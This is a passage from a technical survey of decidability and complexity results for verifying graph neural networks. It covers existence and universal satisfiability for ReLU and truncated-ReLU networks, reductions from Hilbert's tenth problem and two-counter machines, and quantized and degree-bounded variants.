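Let a be the number of red nodes in such a graph, and suppose that no node has an edge to itself. The number of blue nodes equals the number of edges from red to blue, which equals the number of edges from red to red. This number is at most a(a − 1), so ten red nodes allow at most 90 blue ones. The limit grows with the square of a, and no system of linear conditions describes it exactly.

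The equations for GP² ignore the limit of one edge in each direction between two nodes. For example, they permit a graph with two red nodes and 100 blue ones, with 50 parallel edges in each direction between the red nodes. Taking 26 copies gives 52 red nodes, 2,600 blue nodes and 2,600 edges between red nodes. The red nodes form 52 · 51 = 2,652 ordered pairs, so the edges can be rearranged with at most one per pair. Universal satisfiability requires only that some suitable graph exists, so the larger graph is enough. However, it doesn't work if a readout also requires exactly two red nodes.

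Sälzer reports that, on undirected graphs with finitely many node labels, satisfiability remains decidable for networks with truncated ReLU that use both local and global sums, provided that the two kinds of sums are in separate layers. The result comes from *Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification* by Benedikt, Lu, Perry and Tan (2026). The readout construction produces networks with this separation, so on undirected graphs the universal question for local networks with truncated ReLU is a special case of the existence question they settled.

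The separation matters because truncation reduces each sum to a number between 0 and 1 before the next layer can use it. A layer that adds both kinds of sums can compare the exact counts. For example,

$$\mathrm{TrReLU}(\text{red out-neighbours}-\text{red nodes in the graph}+1)$$

is 1 if the node points to every red node in the graph and 0 otherwise. If the two counts are in separate layers, each has already lost its exact size by the time they meet. Once a layer may mix them, no algorithm can answer the existence question for all networks that sum in both directions.

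### From doubly exponential to exponential time

Benedikt and colleagues list universal satisfiability for local networks with bounded activations as decidable, without giving a complexity class. A time bound for arbitrary eventually constant activation functions would need further assumptions, since evaluating such a function could take arbitrarily long.

For truncated ReLU, running the GP² algorithm on the sentence built from ψ takes doubly exponential time, because ψ can be exponentially longer than the network. A different translation avoids the long formula and lowers the bound to exponential time. This bound follows from the published theorem on GP², as shown below.

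A node can store its numbers in binary, with a new colour for each digit, instead of using a separate formula for every value on the grid. After a given layer, each number is k/p for a whole number k between 0 and p. Even if p is 10³⁰, 100 colours are enough to store k.

A Presburger quantifier can add up numbers stored in this way. The two-layer network N5 accepts a node if the layer-1 values k/6 of its out-neighbours add up to at least 3/6. The formula for this used six separate counts, one for each non-zero value. Let D₀, D₁ and D₂ be the numbers of out-neighbours whose stored k contains the binary digit for 1, 2 and 4. Three counts are now enough, and the condition becomes

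$$D_0+2D_1+4D_2\ge 3.$$

Suppose a graph has two red nodes and all four possible edges, including an edge from each node to itself. Each node has two red out-neighbours and stores k = 2, so D₁ = 2 and the sum is 4. N5 accepts both nodes, so this graph is a universal witness.

A layer may also use the node's own previous numbers, which a Presburger quantifier over neighbours does not count. We can solve this with an auxiliary node, the helper. Every ordinary node must have an edge to exactly one helper. Then the term

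$$\#_y[x\to y\wedge \mathrm{helper}(y)\wedge \mathrm{digit}(x)]$$

is 1 if x has the digit and 0 if it doesn't. GP² permits this term because the condition inside a quantifier may mention both variables.

The complete GP² sentence requires the following:

1. There is at least one ordinary node, and each ordinary node has exactly one helper among its out-neighbours.
2. At every ordinary node, the stored numbers follow the rules of the network, layer by layer. If the total before truncation lies between 0 and 1, the stored number equals it. If the total is below 0, the stored number is 0, and if it is above 1, the stored number is 1. These totals count only ordinary neighbours.
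3. At every ordinary node, the first number after the last layer is at least 1/2.

If N accepts every node of a graph, adding one helper and the correct digits makes the sentence true. Conversely, if we delete the helpers from any finite model of the sentence, N accepts every remaining node, because the stored numbers are correct after each layer.

The sentence has polynomial length when its coefficients, some of which are 2⁹⁹ or larger, are written in binary. The algorithm of Benedikt and colleagues takes exponential time even with binary coefficients, so the universal question for local networks with truncated ReLU is in EXP. Together with the earlier lower bound from modal logic, this makes the question EXP-complete, both for outgoing-only networks and for those that sum in both directions. The upper bound also covers undirected graphs, because a GP² sentence can require every edge to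 have a reverse edge.

Limiting the number of layers helps much less than it does for the existence question. The universal question is still EXP-hard with three layers, because colours can do the work of the missing layers. To require that every node has an out-neighbour that itself has a red out-neighbour, we introduce a new colour, green, and impose two conditions on every node:

- The node is green exactly when it has a red out-neighbour.
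- The node has a green out-neighbour.

Each condition involves only one step ahead, although the original requirement involves two. The same method turns any formula of the modal logic K, however deeply nested, into a list of short clauses about a node and its out-neighbours. The first layer of the network checks which colours occur among the out-neighbours, the second evaluates each clause, and the third checks that all clauses hold. The method depends on the network accepting every node, because if it only had to accept one, that node's neighbours could be green without having any red out-neighbours.

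## For which networks can no algorithm answer?

The algorithms for truncated ReLU rely on the networks being local and on truncation keeping every number between 0 and 1. Without these restrictions, the two questions are often *undecidable*, meaning no single algorithm gives the right answer for every network. The table shows the status of both questions on directed graphs.

| Family | Existence, truncated ReLU | Universal, truncated ReLU | Existence, ReLU | Universal, ReLU |
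|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, outgoing-only | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete | NEXP-complete | undecidable |
| Local, both directions | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| Global, outgoing-only | in NEXP | in NEXP | undecidable | undecidable |
| Global, both directions | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

Most of these results come from the paper by Benedikt and colleagues that introduced the two questions. The EXP entries also use the later algorithm for GP² by Benedikt and colleagues. The original paper left three entries open: both questions for global, outgoing-only networks with truncated ReLU, and the universal question for local, outgoing-only networks with ReLU. Short arguments, given in full below, settle all three.

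In the two global rows, existence and universality must have the same answer, because adding two layers to a network turns either question into the other. The answers can differ only for local networks. The difference is clearest in the first row, where an algorithm exists for only one of the two questions for ReLU networks.

An undecidable entry doesn't rule out an answer for a particular network. Searching through all finite graphs still confirms every yes answer. But there can be no computable limit on the size of the witness, because trying all graphs up to that size would decide the question.

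### Multiplying with edges

The proofs translate David Hilbert's tenth problem, which is known to be undecidable, into networks. In 1900, Hilbert asked for a method to determine whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists, even if only non-negative solutions count.

We can split any such equation into small equations of the form x = 1, x = y + z or x = y·z. For example, xy + 1 = z becomes u = x·y, w = 1 and z = u + w. Benedikt and colleagues turn a list of small equations into a global network with truncated ReLU that is satisfiable exactly when the list has a solution. An algorithm for the existence question would therefore solve Hilbert's problem.

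In the witness graph, each variable has a group of nodes, and the size of the group is the value of the variable. The equation x = 1 requires a group with one node, which a readout can check. For x = y·z, let the groups for x, y and z be red, blue and green. The network checks two conditions:

1. Every blue node has as many red out-neighbours as there are green nodes in the whole graph.
2. Every red node has exactly one blue in-neighbour.

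By condition 1, the number of edges from blue nodes to red nodes equals the number of blue nodes times the number of green nodes. By condition 2, it also equals the number of red nodes. So the number of red nodes is the number of blue nodes times the number of green nodes. For example, if there are two blue nodes and three green ones, each blue node points to three red nodes, the two sets of three can't overlap, and the graph has six red nodes.

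To encode x = y + z, the construction pairs nodes so that every blue or green node has exactly one red out-neighbour and every red node has exactly one blue or green in-neighbour. A variable usually occurs in several equations, and the edges for one equation could change the neighbour counts for another. Each equation therefore gets its own copy of every group, marked by a further colour, and a readout checks that all copies of a group have the same size.

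Condition 1 compares a local count with a global one. Let r be a blue node's number of red out-neighbours and g the number of green nodes in the graph. One layer computes

$$\mathrm{TrReLU}(r-g+1)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{TrReLU}(g-r+1).$$

If r = g, both numbers are 1. Otherwise one of them is 0, so the next layer can test for equality by combining them with the rule for "and". This comparison requires the network to mix local and global sums in one layer.

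The conditions must all hold throughout the graph, so the network ends with the readout that earlier turned the universal question into an existence question. This readout gives every node the same output, so the network accepts either all nodes of a graph or none. The network is therefore satisfiable exactly when it is universally satisfiable, so a single construction proves both questions undecidable.

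The argument also works on undirected graphs. A blue node can count its red neighbours and a red node its blue neighbours, and the edge count still gives the product. Sälzer therefore lists the existence question on undirected graphs as undecidable for truncated ReLU when one layer may combine local and global sums.

### Outgoing edges alone cannot force a product

A network that never sums over in-neighbours can check condition 1 but not condition 2. The two blue nodes could then point to the same three red nodes, so the graph would need only three red nodes instead of six. If there is at least one blue node, condition 1 alone requires only at least as many red nodes as green ones. This is a linear inequality, and algorithms can solve systems of linear inequalities in whole numbers.

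The same idea works for every global, outgoing-only network with truncated ReLU. Only finitely many histories are possible, so the algorithm doesn't search for a graph, but for the number of nodes with each history:

1. For each history g on the grid, introduce an unknown n_g for the number of nodes with this history.
2. For each history h, require either n_h = 0 or the existence of suitable out-neighbours. This means that there are whole numbers k_g, each between 0 and n_g, such that a node with k_g out-neighbours of each history g has history h itself.
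3. For the existence question, require n_h ≥ 1 for some history h that ends in acceptance. For the universal question, require n_h = 0 for every history that ends in rejection, and at least one positive n_h.

In step 2, the total for layer t before truncation is

$$C_t\,h[t-1]+A^{\mathrm{out}}_t\sum_g k_g\,g[t-1]+R_t\sum_g n_g\,g[t-1]+b_t.$$

The histories g and h are fixed lists of numbers, so this expression is linear in the unknowns. Its entries must match those of h[t] in the same way as in the characteristic system.

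We can get a solution of the system from any witness graph by counting its nodes. To turn a solution back into a graph, we create n_h nodes for each history h and give each of them k_g out-neighbours with history g, chosen in any way. An edge from v to u changes nothing at u, so the choices for different nodes cannot conflict. Every node then gets the numbers in its intended history, layer by layer.

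Both questions are therefore decidable for this family. The system has at most exponentially many unknowns and conditions, and if it is solvable, it has a solution of at most exponential length, so both questions are in NEXP. This is consistent with a result by Chernobrovkin and colleagues, who prove that satisfiability with global readout is NEXP-complete for networks that calculate with limited precision.

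The argument fails if the network also sums over in-neighbours. Each edge then affects both of its endpoints, so the choices made at the two ends have to agree. If n nodes each have k edges, there are n·k edges in total, and the condition is no longer linear when both n and k are unknown.

### What ReLU adds to a readout

ReLU makes the outgoing-only global family undecidable again. An example from Benedikt and colleagues shows how a product can arise without any edges. Let N7 be the following network for graphs whose only colour is red. Let r be the number of red nodes and m the total number of nodes.

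- Layer 1 sums the colour over all nodes, so every node gets the number r.
- Layer 2 sums this number over all nodes, which gives r·m, and computes p = ReLU(r·m − 6) and q = ReLU(6 − r·m).
- Layer 3 outputs ReLU(1 − p − q).

| Red nodes r | All nodes m | r·m | p | q | Output | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | no |
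| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

N7 accepts the nodes of a graph exactly when 6 = r·m. Since r can't exceed m, the first two rows show the only possibilities. With truncated ReLU and the same weights, layer 1 would give every node the number 1 if the graph contained a red node. The network would then accept any six-node graph with at least one red node.

For Hilbert's problem, a network has to multiply the sizes of two arbitrary groups, and N7 always uses the whole graph as one of them. To check z = x·y, the general construction therefore marks some of the nodes and adds a helper colour:

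1. A readout gives every node the number x, and every node counts its helper-coloured out-neighbours.
2. Every marked node must have exactly x such out-neighbours, and every other node must have none.
3. A second readout counts the marked nodes, which must number y, and adds up the counts from step 1, which must total z.

If x = 2 and y = 3, three marked nodes each have edges to two helper-coloured nodes, which makes 6 edges in total. The three marked nodes may all point to the same two helpers. The proof for truncated ReLU has to count the red nodes at the far ends of the edges, so it must rule out this sharing. A ReLU network can add up the edges themselves, so the number arriving at each node doesn't matter.

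The final layers again use only sums over the whole graph, so all nodes get the same answer. Both questions are therefore undecidable for global, outgoing-only networks with ReLU. They are also undecidable for global networks that sum in both directions, because those networks include the outgoing-only ones.

### Counting two-step walks

A local network has no readout, but with ReLU it can pass a large count from one node to the next. Suppose layer 1 stores each node's number of blue out-neighbours, and layer 2 adds up these numbers over a node's out-neighbours. The sum is the number of two-step walks that start at the node and end at a blue node. If a node's three out-neighbours have 10, 20 and 30 blue out-neighbours, layer 2 gives 60. With truncated ReLU, layer 1 would reduce each count to 1, and the sum in layer 2 would be 3.

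Changing the weights cannot fix this. Benedikt and colleagues consider a test that accepts a node if it has as many two-step walks to green nodes as to blue nodes. A ReLU network can perform this test by counting both kinds of walk and comparing the counts as N7 does, but no local network with truncated ReLU can perform it.

The proof uses a tree whose root points to two nodes, u and w. Node u points to some number of green leaves, and w to some number of blue leaves. In the first layer of any given local network with truncated ReLU, each number at w comes from truncating a total of the form a + n·c, where n is the number of blue leaves and a and c don't depend on n. For large enough n, the result is 1 if c is positive and 0 if c is negative. If c is 0, n makes no difference.

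The same argument applies to u and to the later layers, so each network has some number beyond which further leaves don't change any result. If this number is 1,000, the network computes the same result for the root whether the tree has 1,000 green and 1,000 blue leaves or 1,000 green and 1,001 blue leaves, although only the first tree should pass.

### Existence: one node checks the equations

For local ReLU networks, Benedikt and colleagues again use Hilbert's tenth problem to prove that the existence question is undecidable. The accepted node, which we call the root, replaces the readout. The value of a variable x is now the number of the root's out-neighbours with the colour for x.

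The root can check x = 1 and x = y + z from its own counts. For a product z = x·y, some of its out-neighbours are marked, and each marked one must have exactly x helper-coloured out-neighbours. But x is the root's count, and the out-neighbours have to know it to check their own. They get it by summing over in-neighbours:

1. In layer 1, the root counts its out-neighbours of each colour.
2. In layer 2, every node adds up these counts over its in-neighbours. If the root is a node's only in-neighbour, the node gets exactly the root's counts, including x.
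3. Each of the root's out-neighbours checks that it has only one in-neighbour. It also checks that it has x helper-coloured out-neighbours if it is marked and none if it isn't.
4. The root adds up the results. All of its out-neighbours must pass, y of them must be marked, and their helper counts must total z.

For x = 2 and y = 3, the root has three marked out-neighbours, each with two helper-coloured out-neighbours. This gives six two-step walks from the root to helpers, so z must be 6.

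If an out-neighbour had a second in-neighbour, layer 2 would add the second in-neighbour's counts to the root's and give a wrong value for x. Step 3 rules this out. So the network accepts some node exactly when the equations have a solution, and no algorithm can answer the existence question for local networks that sum in both directions with ReLU. Sälzer reports that the question is also undecidable for local ReLU networks on undirected coloured graphs.

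This construction doesn't settle the universal question, because the network is built to accept the root and usually rejects other nodes. For example, if the list contains the equation x = 1, each accepted node needs an out-neighbour with the colour for x. A leaf has no out-neighbours, so the network rejects it.

### Universality: every node checks one step

For the universal question, Benedikt and colleagues use a different undecidable problem. A *two-counter machine* is a very simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters, c₀ and c₁, each of which holds a non-negative whole number. There are three kinds of instruction:

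- INC(c) adds 1 to the counter c and goes to the next instruction.
- IF c = 0 GOTO j goes to instruction j if c is 0. Otherwise, it subtracts 1 from c and goes to the next instruction.
- HALT stops the machine.

The machine starts at instruction 1 with both counters at 0. A *configuration* consists of the number of the current instruction and the values of the two counters, so the first configuration is (1; 0, 0). Marvin Minsky showed that such machines can carry out any computation that a computer program can. Therefore, no algorithm can determine for every two-counter machine whether it ever halts.

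The following machine has three instructions:

1. INC(c₀)
2. IF c₀ = 0 GOTO 1
3. HALT

The machine passes through the configurations (1; 0, 0), (2; 1, 0) and (3; 0, 0). Instruction 1 raises c₀ to 1. Since c₀ is then not 0, instruction 2 lowers it back to 0 and the machine moves to instruction 3, where it halts.

The network's witness is a graph that records such a run. Each configuration becomes a node whose colour is the number of its instruction. If c₀ is 5 in that configuration, the node has five out-neighbours with a colour for c₀, and c₁ is encoded the same way. A start node comes before the first configuration, and an end node comes after the last. For the machine above, the graph has six nodes and ten edges.

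| Node | Colour | Edges to | Own c₀ | Two-step walks to c₀ nodes | Condition on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | start | v₁ | 0 | 0 | The next node has colour 1 and no counter nodes. |
| v₁ | 1 | v₂, s | 0 | 1 | The next node has colour 2, and c₀ rises by 1. |
| v₂ | 2 | v₃, s, d | 1 | 0 | The next node has colour 3, and c₀ falls by 1. |
| v₃ | 3 | t, s | 0 | 0 | The next node is an end node. |
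| t | end | s | 0 | 0 | (none) |
| d | c₀ | s | 0 | 0 | (none) |

Every node except s has an edge back to s. The edge list in the preprint by Benedikt and colleagues omits these edges, but the conditions in the proof require them.

The crucial check compares the counters of two successive configurations. From v₁, the only two-step walk to a c₀ node goes through v₂ to d. Start, end and counter nodes never point to counter nodes, so in general the number of such walks equals the next configuration's value for c₀. A ReLU network computes this number in two layers and subtracts the node's own c₀ count. At v₁ the difference is 1 − 0 = 1, as INC(c₀) requires, and at v₂ it is 0 − 1 = −1. If we removed d, the difference at v₁ would be 0, and the network would reject v₁.

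The network accepts a node if the node has exactly one colour and satisfies the conditions for that colour:

- A start node has exactly one out-neighbour, which has colour 1 and no counter nodes.
- An end node or counter node has exactly one out-neighbour, which is a start node.
- A configuration node has exactly one start node among its out-neighbours, and exactly one out-neighbour that is either a configuration node or an end node. The latter has to be the correct next step.
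- A configuration node has exactly one in-neighbour that is a start node or a configuration node, and it has no end nodes or counter nodes among its in-neighbours.

If the machine halts, the network accepts every node in the graph of the machine's run. Conversely, suppose the network accepts every node of some finite graph. Every node that isn't a start node points to one, so the graph contains a start node. The earlier modal construction used a hub in the same way. The start node leads to a node with the configuration (1; 0, 0), which leads to a node with the next configuration, and so on.

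This chain can't return to one of its own configuration nodes, because that node would then have two in-neighbours of a kind it may have only one of. Since the graph is finite, the chain has to stop, and it can stop only at an end node after a HALT instruction. The chain is therefore a complete run of the machine, so the machine halts. An algorithm for the universal question would decide whether any given two-counter machine halts, which is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists.

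The existence question is trivial for these networks because they accept an end node that points to a start node, whatever the machine does. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring all nodes to pass their checks together.

### Outgoing-only ReLU networks: an algorithm for existence

The proof for the existence question requires the root to send its count x to its out-neighbours. A local, outgoing-only network can't do this, because a node's numbers never depend on the nodes that point to it. Benedikt and colleagues prove that the existence question is NEXP-complete for these networks, both for ReLU and for all piecewise linear activation functions.

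With ReLU, there are infinitely many possible histories, so an algorithm can't list them all, but it can describe them all with a single formula. In existential Presburger arithmetic, formulas are built from linear inequalities over whole numbers, using "and", "or" and "there is". *Presburger arithmetic with stars* adds one operation. If φ is a condition on lists of numbers, φ* holds for every list that is a sum of finitely many lists satisfying φ. The sum may have no terms, which gives a list of zeros.

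For example, let φ(x) be the condition "x = 3 or x = 5". Then φ*(x) holds for 0, 3, 5, 6 and every number from 8 onwards, but not for 1, 2, 4 or 7. Take a network that accepts a node if each of its out-neighbours has exactly three or exactly five red out-neighbours, and these numbers add up to 7. This network is unsatisfiable because φ*(7) is false. If we replace 7 with 8, the network accepts a root with two out-neighbours, one of which points to three red nodes and the other to five.

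The star matches what a layer does, since a node adds up the numbers of its out-neighbours without limit on how many there are. The formula for all possible histories grows layer by layer. After multiplying all numbers by a common denominator to make them whole, we can define conditions H₀, H₁ and so on up to H_L:

1. H₀ holds for a list x₀ of input numbers if each of them represents 0 or 1.
2. H_ℓ holds for a history (x₀, …, x_ℓ) if x₀ satisfies H₀ and there is a list (y₀, …, y_{ℓ−1}) satisfying H*_{ℓ−1} such that every layer t from 1 to ℓ gives the right result:

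$$x_t=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(C_t\,x_{t-1}+A^{\mathrm{out}}_t\,y_{t-1}+b_t\big).$$

Here the y-list is the sum of the out-neighbours' histories. The network is satisfiable exactly when some list satisfies H_L and its final first number is at least 1/2. Each condition uses the previous one only once, so the formula has polynomial length, with one level of nested stars per layer. Christoph Haase and Georg Zetzsche proved in 2019 that satisfiability for such formulas is NEXP-complete, and NP-complete if the number of nested stars is fixed. The existence question for outgoing-only ReLU networks is therefore NP-complete when the number of layers is fixed.

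The formula is useful only if every history that satisfies it occurs at a node of some graph. Suppose the y-list is the sum of three histories, and we already have three graphs containing nodes v₁, v₂ and v₃ with these histories. We put the graphs side by side, add a new root with the required colours, and draw edges from it to v₁, v₂ and v₃. The new edges leave the numbers at v₁, v₂ and v₃ unchanged, since the network never sums over in-neighbours. The root therefore receives the sum in the formula.

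To prove NEXP-hardness, Benedikt and colleagues translate in the other direction, from a formula with stars to a network. Each star becomes a sum over out-neighbours. The network also compares the number of out-neighbours that satisfy the inner formula with the total number of out-neighbours, so that none can contribute to the sum without satisfying the formula.

Joining graphs under a new root doesn't help with universal satisfiability. The formula H_L requires acceptance only at the root. It describes the root's out-neighbours only up to layer L − 1, their out-neighbours up to layer L − 2, and the nodes at the bottom only by their colours. The network may reject any of these lower nodes, and adding another root above them doesn't change that. To require acceptance at every node, we would have to describe each node's full history in terms of its out-neighbours' full histories, so H_L would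 appear in its own definition.

### The universal question without in-neighbours

The machine construction almost works for outgoing-only networks. The two-step walks follow edges forwards, and only the last condition on configuration nodes mentions in-neighbours. If we simply drop that condition, the network may wrongly accept every node of a graph for a machine that runs forever. Take the earlier machine and change its third instruction:

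1. INC(c₀)
2. IF c₀ = 0 GOTO 1
3. IF c₁ = 0 GOTO 1

Since c₁ is always 0, the machine repeats the configurations (1; 0, 0), (2; 1, 0) and (3; 0, 0) forever. We can delete the end node t from the earlier graph and add an edge from v₃ to v₁. Every remaining condition holds at every node. The original network rejects v₁ because v₁ has two relevant in-neighbours, s and v₃, but an outgoing-only network can't detect this.

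We can avoid the problem by changing the machine instead of the network. We add a third counter to each two-counter machine as a clock, which goes up by 1 with every step of the original program and never decreases. Minsky's method then stores the three counter values a, b and c in one counter as 2ᵃ·3ᵇ·5ᶜ and uses a second counter for intermediate calculations. The resulting two-counter machine halts exactly when the original does. If it doesn't halt, the clock grows without limit, so the run contains infinitely many different configurations.

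Now build the outgoing-only network for the new machine, without the condition on in-neighbours:

1. If the machine halts, the graph of its run is finite, and the network accepts every node.
2. If the network accepts every node of a finite graph, the graph contains a start node, followed by a chain of configuration nodes that records the machine's run.
3. If this chain never reached an end node, it would have to pass through the same nodes repeatedly, because the graph is finite. The run would then contain only finitely many configurations, which the clock rules out. So the chain reaches an end node, and the machine halts.

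The universal question is therefore undecidable for local, outgoing-only networks with ReLU. Fixing the number of layers doesn't make it decidable in general, because the same number of layers is enough for every machine. A larger machine needs more colours and more numbers per node, but the network can check all its instructions in parallel. The existence question with that number of layers is in NP.

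The earlier method of folding an infinite graph into a finite one fails here because it needs a finite number of histories. If a machine with a clock never halts, its run forms an infinite graph in which the network accepts every node and each node has finitely many out-neighbours. But the counter values grow without limit, so infinitely many histories occur, and no finite graph can replace the infinite one.

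## What changes when numbers, degrees or graph sizes are limited?

The undecidability proofs for ReLU networks need nodes that can store arbitrarily large counts exactly. A real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and the graphs in an application may have few nodes or few edges per node. These limits make some of the undecidable cases decidable, though deciding them often takes a lot of time or memory.

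| Limit | Existence question | Universal question |
|---|---|---|
| n-bit numbers, local, outgoing-only | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |
| n-bit numbers, outgoing-only with global readout | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| At most m nodes | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| At most d neighbours per node, colours as labels | in PSPACE | in EXP |
| At most d neighbours per node, fractions as labels | NEXP-complete | undecidable |
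| No negative weights, ReLU | polynomial time | polynomial time |

The numbers n, m and d are given in unary as part of the input. The papers this table draws on study the existence question. The last column and the polynomial-time entry for existence follow from arguments below.

### Numbers with a fixed number of bits

A *quantized* network does all its arithmetic with n-bit numbers. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, study quantized networks that sum over out-neighbours. One of their examples, a 16-bit format with four decimal places, has values from −3.2767 to 3.2767. If the format *saturates*, a sum above this range becomes the largest value, so a node that adds 1 for each neighbour can't distinguish four neighbours from five. Longer formats have the same problem at larger numbers, so a counter machine's counters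 eventually stop at the largest value.

Rounding can also change which nodes a network accepts. The earlier network with weight 1/6 accepts a node with three red out-neighbours, because 3/6 reaches the threshold. If the format keeps only the first four decimals of the weight, the total is 3 · 0.1666 = 0.4998, and the network rejects the node. So an answer about the exact network may not hold for the quantized one.

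On average, the loss of accuracy is small. Chernobrovkin and colleagues took 9,000 trained networks for random graphs and 80 for protein interaction data, and converted their weights to 8-bit integers. Accuracy generally changed by no more than one percentage point. On the protein data, it dropped markedly only below about 6 bits.

Sälzer and colleagues prove that the existence question is PSPACE-complete for local sums. The upper bound holds for every activation function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial memory, including ReLU. Their algorithm, like the earlier one for truncated ReLU, searches for a tree and keeps only one branch in memory. It goes through a node's out-neighbours one at a time and adds their values to running totals, instead of guessing how many neighbours of each type the node has. At the end, the totals must equal the sums guessed for the node.

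A node never needs more than exponentially many neighbours. If it needs k sums of n bits each, adding the neighbours one at a time produces at most 2^(nk) different lists of running totals. Whenever a list occurs twice, we can delete the neighbours added between the two occurrences without changing the result. Counting the neighbours therefore takes only about nk bits.

The paper illustrates the search with a graph neural network that looks for bots in a fictitious social network. For an account that sends x messages per minute, the first output is ReLU(x/125), and the second is its neighbours' total messages per minute divided by 1,000. Every account that sends at least 100 messages per minute must get a first output of at least 0.9. To find an account that violates this requirement, the algorithm guesses 0.8 for the first output, which fits x = 100, and 1 for the second, which fits four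 neighbours that each send 250 messages per minute. The resulting graph is a counterexample. If the required output were only 0.6, no counterexample would exist, because an account that sends at least 100 messages per minute gets at least 100/125 = 0.8.

The problem remains PSPACE-hard even with three-bit numbers, because the hard instances need only saturating arithmetic on the whole numbers from −2 to 3. These instances are the trees of alternating choices described earlier. Each node has a yes or no for each variable and at most two out-neighbours, so the network never has to count beyond three. The problem is in NP if the number of layers is fixed and each node has at most d out-neighbours, because this limits the depth and width of the tree. For three layers and d = 4, the tree has at most 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 nodes.

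Sälzer and colleagues don't consider the universal question, but we can adapt Spaan's deletion procedure for modal logic to it. With n-bit arithmetic there are at most exponentially many histories. We start with those that end in acceptance, and repeatedly delete any history if no collection of out-neighbours with remaining histories can produce the sums it requires. To test this, we search through the possible lists of running totals, which are also at most exponential in number. The answer is yes if any history is left.

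If we make enough copies of each surviving history, the copies form a finite graph, as in the earlier construction for outgoing-only networks. Conversely, every history in a universal witness survives. The procedure takes exponential time. The lower bound from modal logic carries over because networks built from modal formulas need only small numbers. The universal question is therefore EXP-complete for this family with saturating arithmetic, whereas it is undecidable for exact ReLU networks.

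The deletion procedure fails for networks that also sum over in-neighbours. N4, the test that only infinite graphs pass everywhere, still works with three-bit numbers, and the procedure would wrongly answer yes for it. None of the papers on quantized networks discussed here gives a bound for this case.

### Limited precision with a global readout

If the network also has a global readout, the tree search no longer works, because every node contributes to the sums at every other node. Chernobrovkin and colleagues instead group the nodes of the unknown graph by their values. A *Hintikka set* assigns one value to every part of the calculation, and these values must be consistent with the node's own arithmetic. If the formula for the network has length s, there are at most 2^(ns) such sets.

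For each Hintikka set H, the algorithm introduces two unknown sets of nodes. One contains the nodes whose values are those in H, and the other contains the out-neighbours that all these nodes share. Sharing is harmless because the networks are outgoing-only. The algorithm then writes down the following conditions:

- Every node belongs to exactly one Hintikka set.
- If any node has the values in H, the values of its out-neighbours add up to the local sums in H.
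- The values of all nodes add up to the global sums in H.
- At least one node has values that lead to acceptance.

These conditions concern only sets and their sizes, and deciding whether suitable sets exist is in NP. Since the list of conditions is exponentially long, the whole problem is in NEXP.

The proof takes the sum of c nodes with the value k to be c · k, where c, like k, is an n-bit number. This is correct for saturating whole numbers but not for every format. If the largest number is 7, a hundred nodes with the value 1/2 add up to 7, but the count stops at 7, so the product is only 3.5. The paper notes that the step also fails for floating-point numbers, where the order of addition can change a sum, and it assumes a fixed order.

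For the lower bound, they use the tiled floor of 2ᵏ by 2ᵏ cells with binary row and column numbers. A local network can't guarantee that the graph is such a floor, but a network with a readout can require the following:

1. There is a cell with both numbers 0, and every cell leads to a cell one step east and a cell one step north. Auxiliary nodes coloured "east" and "north" mark the directions, because the graph has only one kind of edge. Every pair of row and column numbers therefore occurs.
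2. The readout checks that the graph has at most 4ᵏ cells, so no pair occurs twice.

The network also checks that neighbouring tiles match, so it accepts a node exactly when the given tiles can cover the floor. The witness needs 4ᵏ cells, although 2k colours are enough for the coordinates. The numbers must have at least 2k bits because the readout must count all the cells. An existence witness for a local network can also be exponentially large, but the algorithm can check it branch by branch. The floor can't be split into separate branches because each cell depends on neighbours in all four directions.

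The universal question is also NEXP-complete, although the paper doesn't state this. For the upper bound, we replace the last condition in the list with two: no node has values that lead to rejection, and the graph is not empty. The lower bound follows from the earlier translation between the two questions for global networks.

Chernobrovkin and colleagues also prove NEXP-completeness for networks with readout, exact whole numbers and truncated ReLU. Their proof supplies the lower bound missing from the earlier table. Both questions are NEXP-complete for global, outgoing-only networks with truncated ReLU.

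### A limit on the number of nodes

Both questions are in NP if the witness may have at most m nodes, because the graph is a short certificate. Chernobrovkin and colleagues prove that the existence question is NP-complete for quantized networks with readout. The hard instances don't use edges. As in the earlier translation of 3-SAT, the network evaluates a logical formula on a node's own colours, so the problem is already hard for m = 1. In a graph with one node, accepting some node means accepting every node, so the universal question is NP-complete too.

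The number of candidates still grows quickly. With ten nodes and five colours, there are 2¹⁵⁰ ways to choose the edges and colours if graphs that differ only in their node names are counted separately. A negative answer also applies only to graphs up to the chosen size. The earlier network that counts in binary with 20 colours has no universal witness with fewer than 1,048,576 nodes, so a search up to a thousand nodes would find nothing even though the network is universally satisfiable.

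### A limit on the number of neighbours

In chemistry, a limit on degree, the number of neighbours a node has, is often more natural. A carbon atom, for example, has at most four neighbours. Sälzer and Lange prove that the existence question is decidable for local ReLU networks on undirected graphs if no node has more than d neighbours. Their result allows labels to be arbitrary numbers, such as an atom's measured charge, instead of colours.

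The algorithm unravels the graph into a tree. For L layers and degree d, there are only finitely many tree shapes to try. For each shape, the whole calculation becomes a single ordinary neural network whose inputs are the labels of the tree's nodes. We can decide whether some choice of inputs gives an accepted output because, once we fix which ReLU units are positive, all the conditions are linear inequalities.

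With d = 3 and two layers, the tree has at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 nodes. With thirty layers, it can have more than three billion, so the ordinary network can be exponentially larger than the original. This suggests NEXP as an upper bound. Sälzer cites a proof of this bound from a 2025 doctoral thesis and shows that the problem is NEXP-hard even for d = 3 and truncated ReLU. The problem is therefore NEXP-complete.

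The hardness proof encodes the run of a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A configuration consists of the machine's state, the symbol under its head, and the tape to the left and right of the head. Suppose the tape uses eight symbols, numbered 1 to 8, with 1 as the blank. Each side of the tape then becomes a decimal fraction, read outward from the head. If the symbols to the right are 3, 5 and 2, followed by blanks, the fraction is 0.352111….

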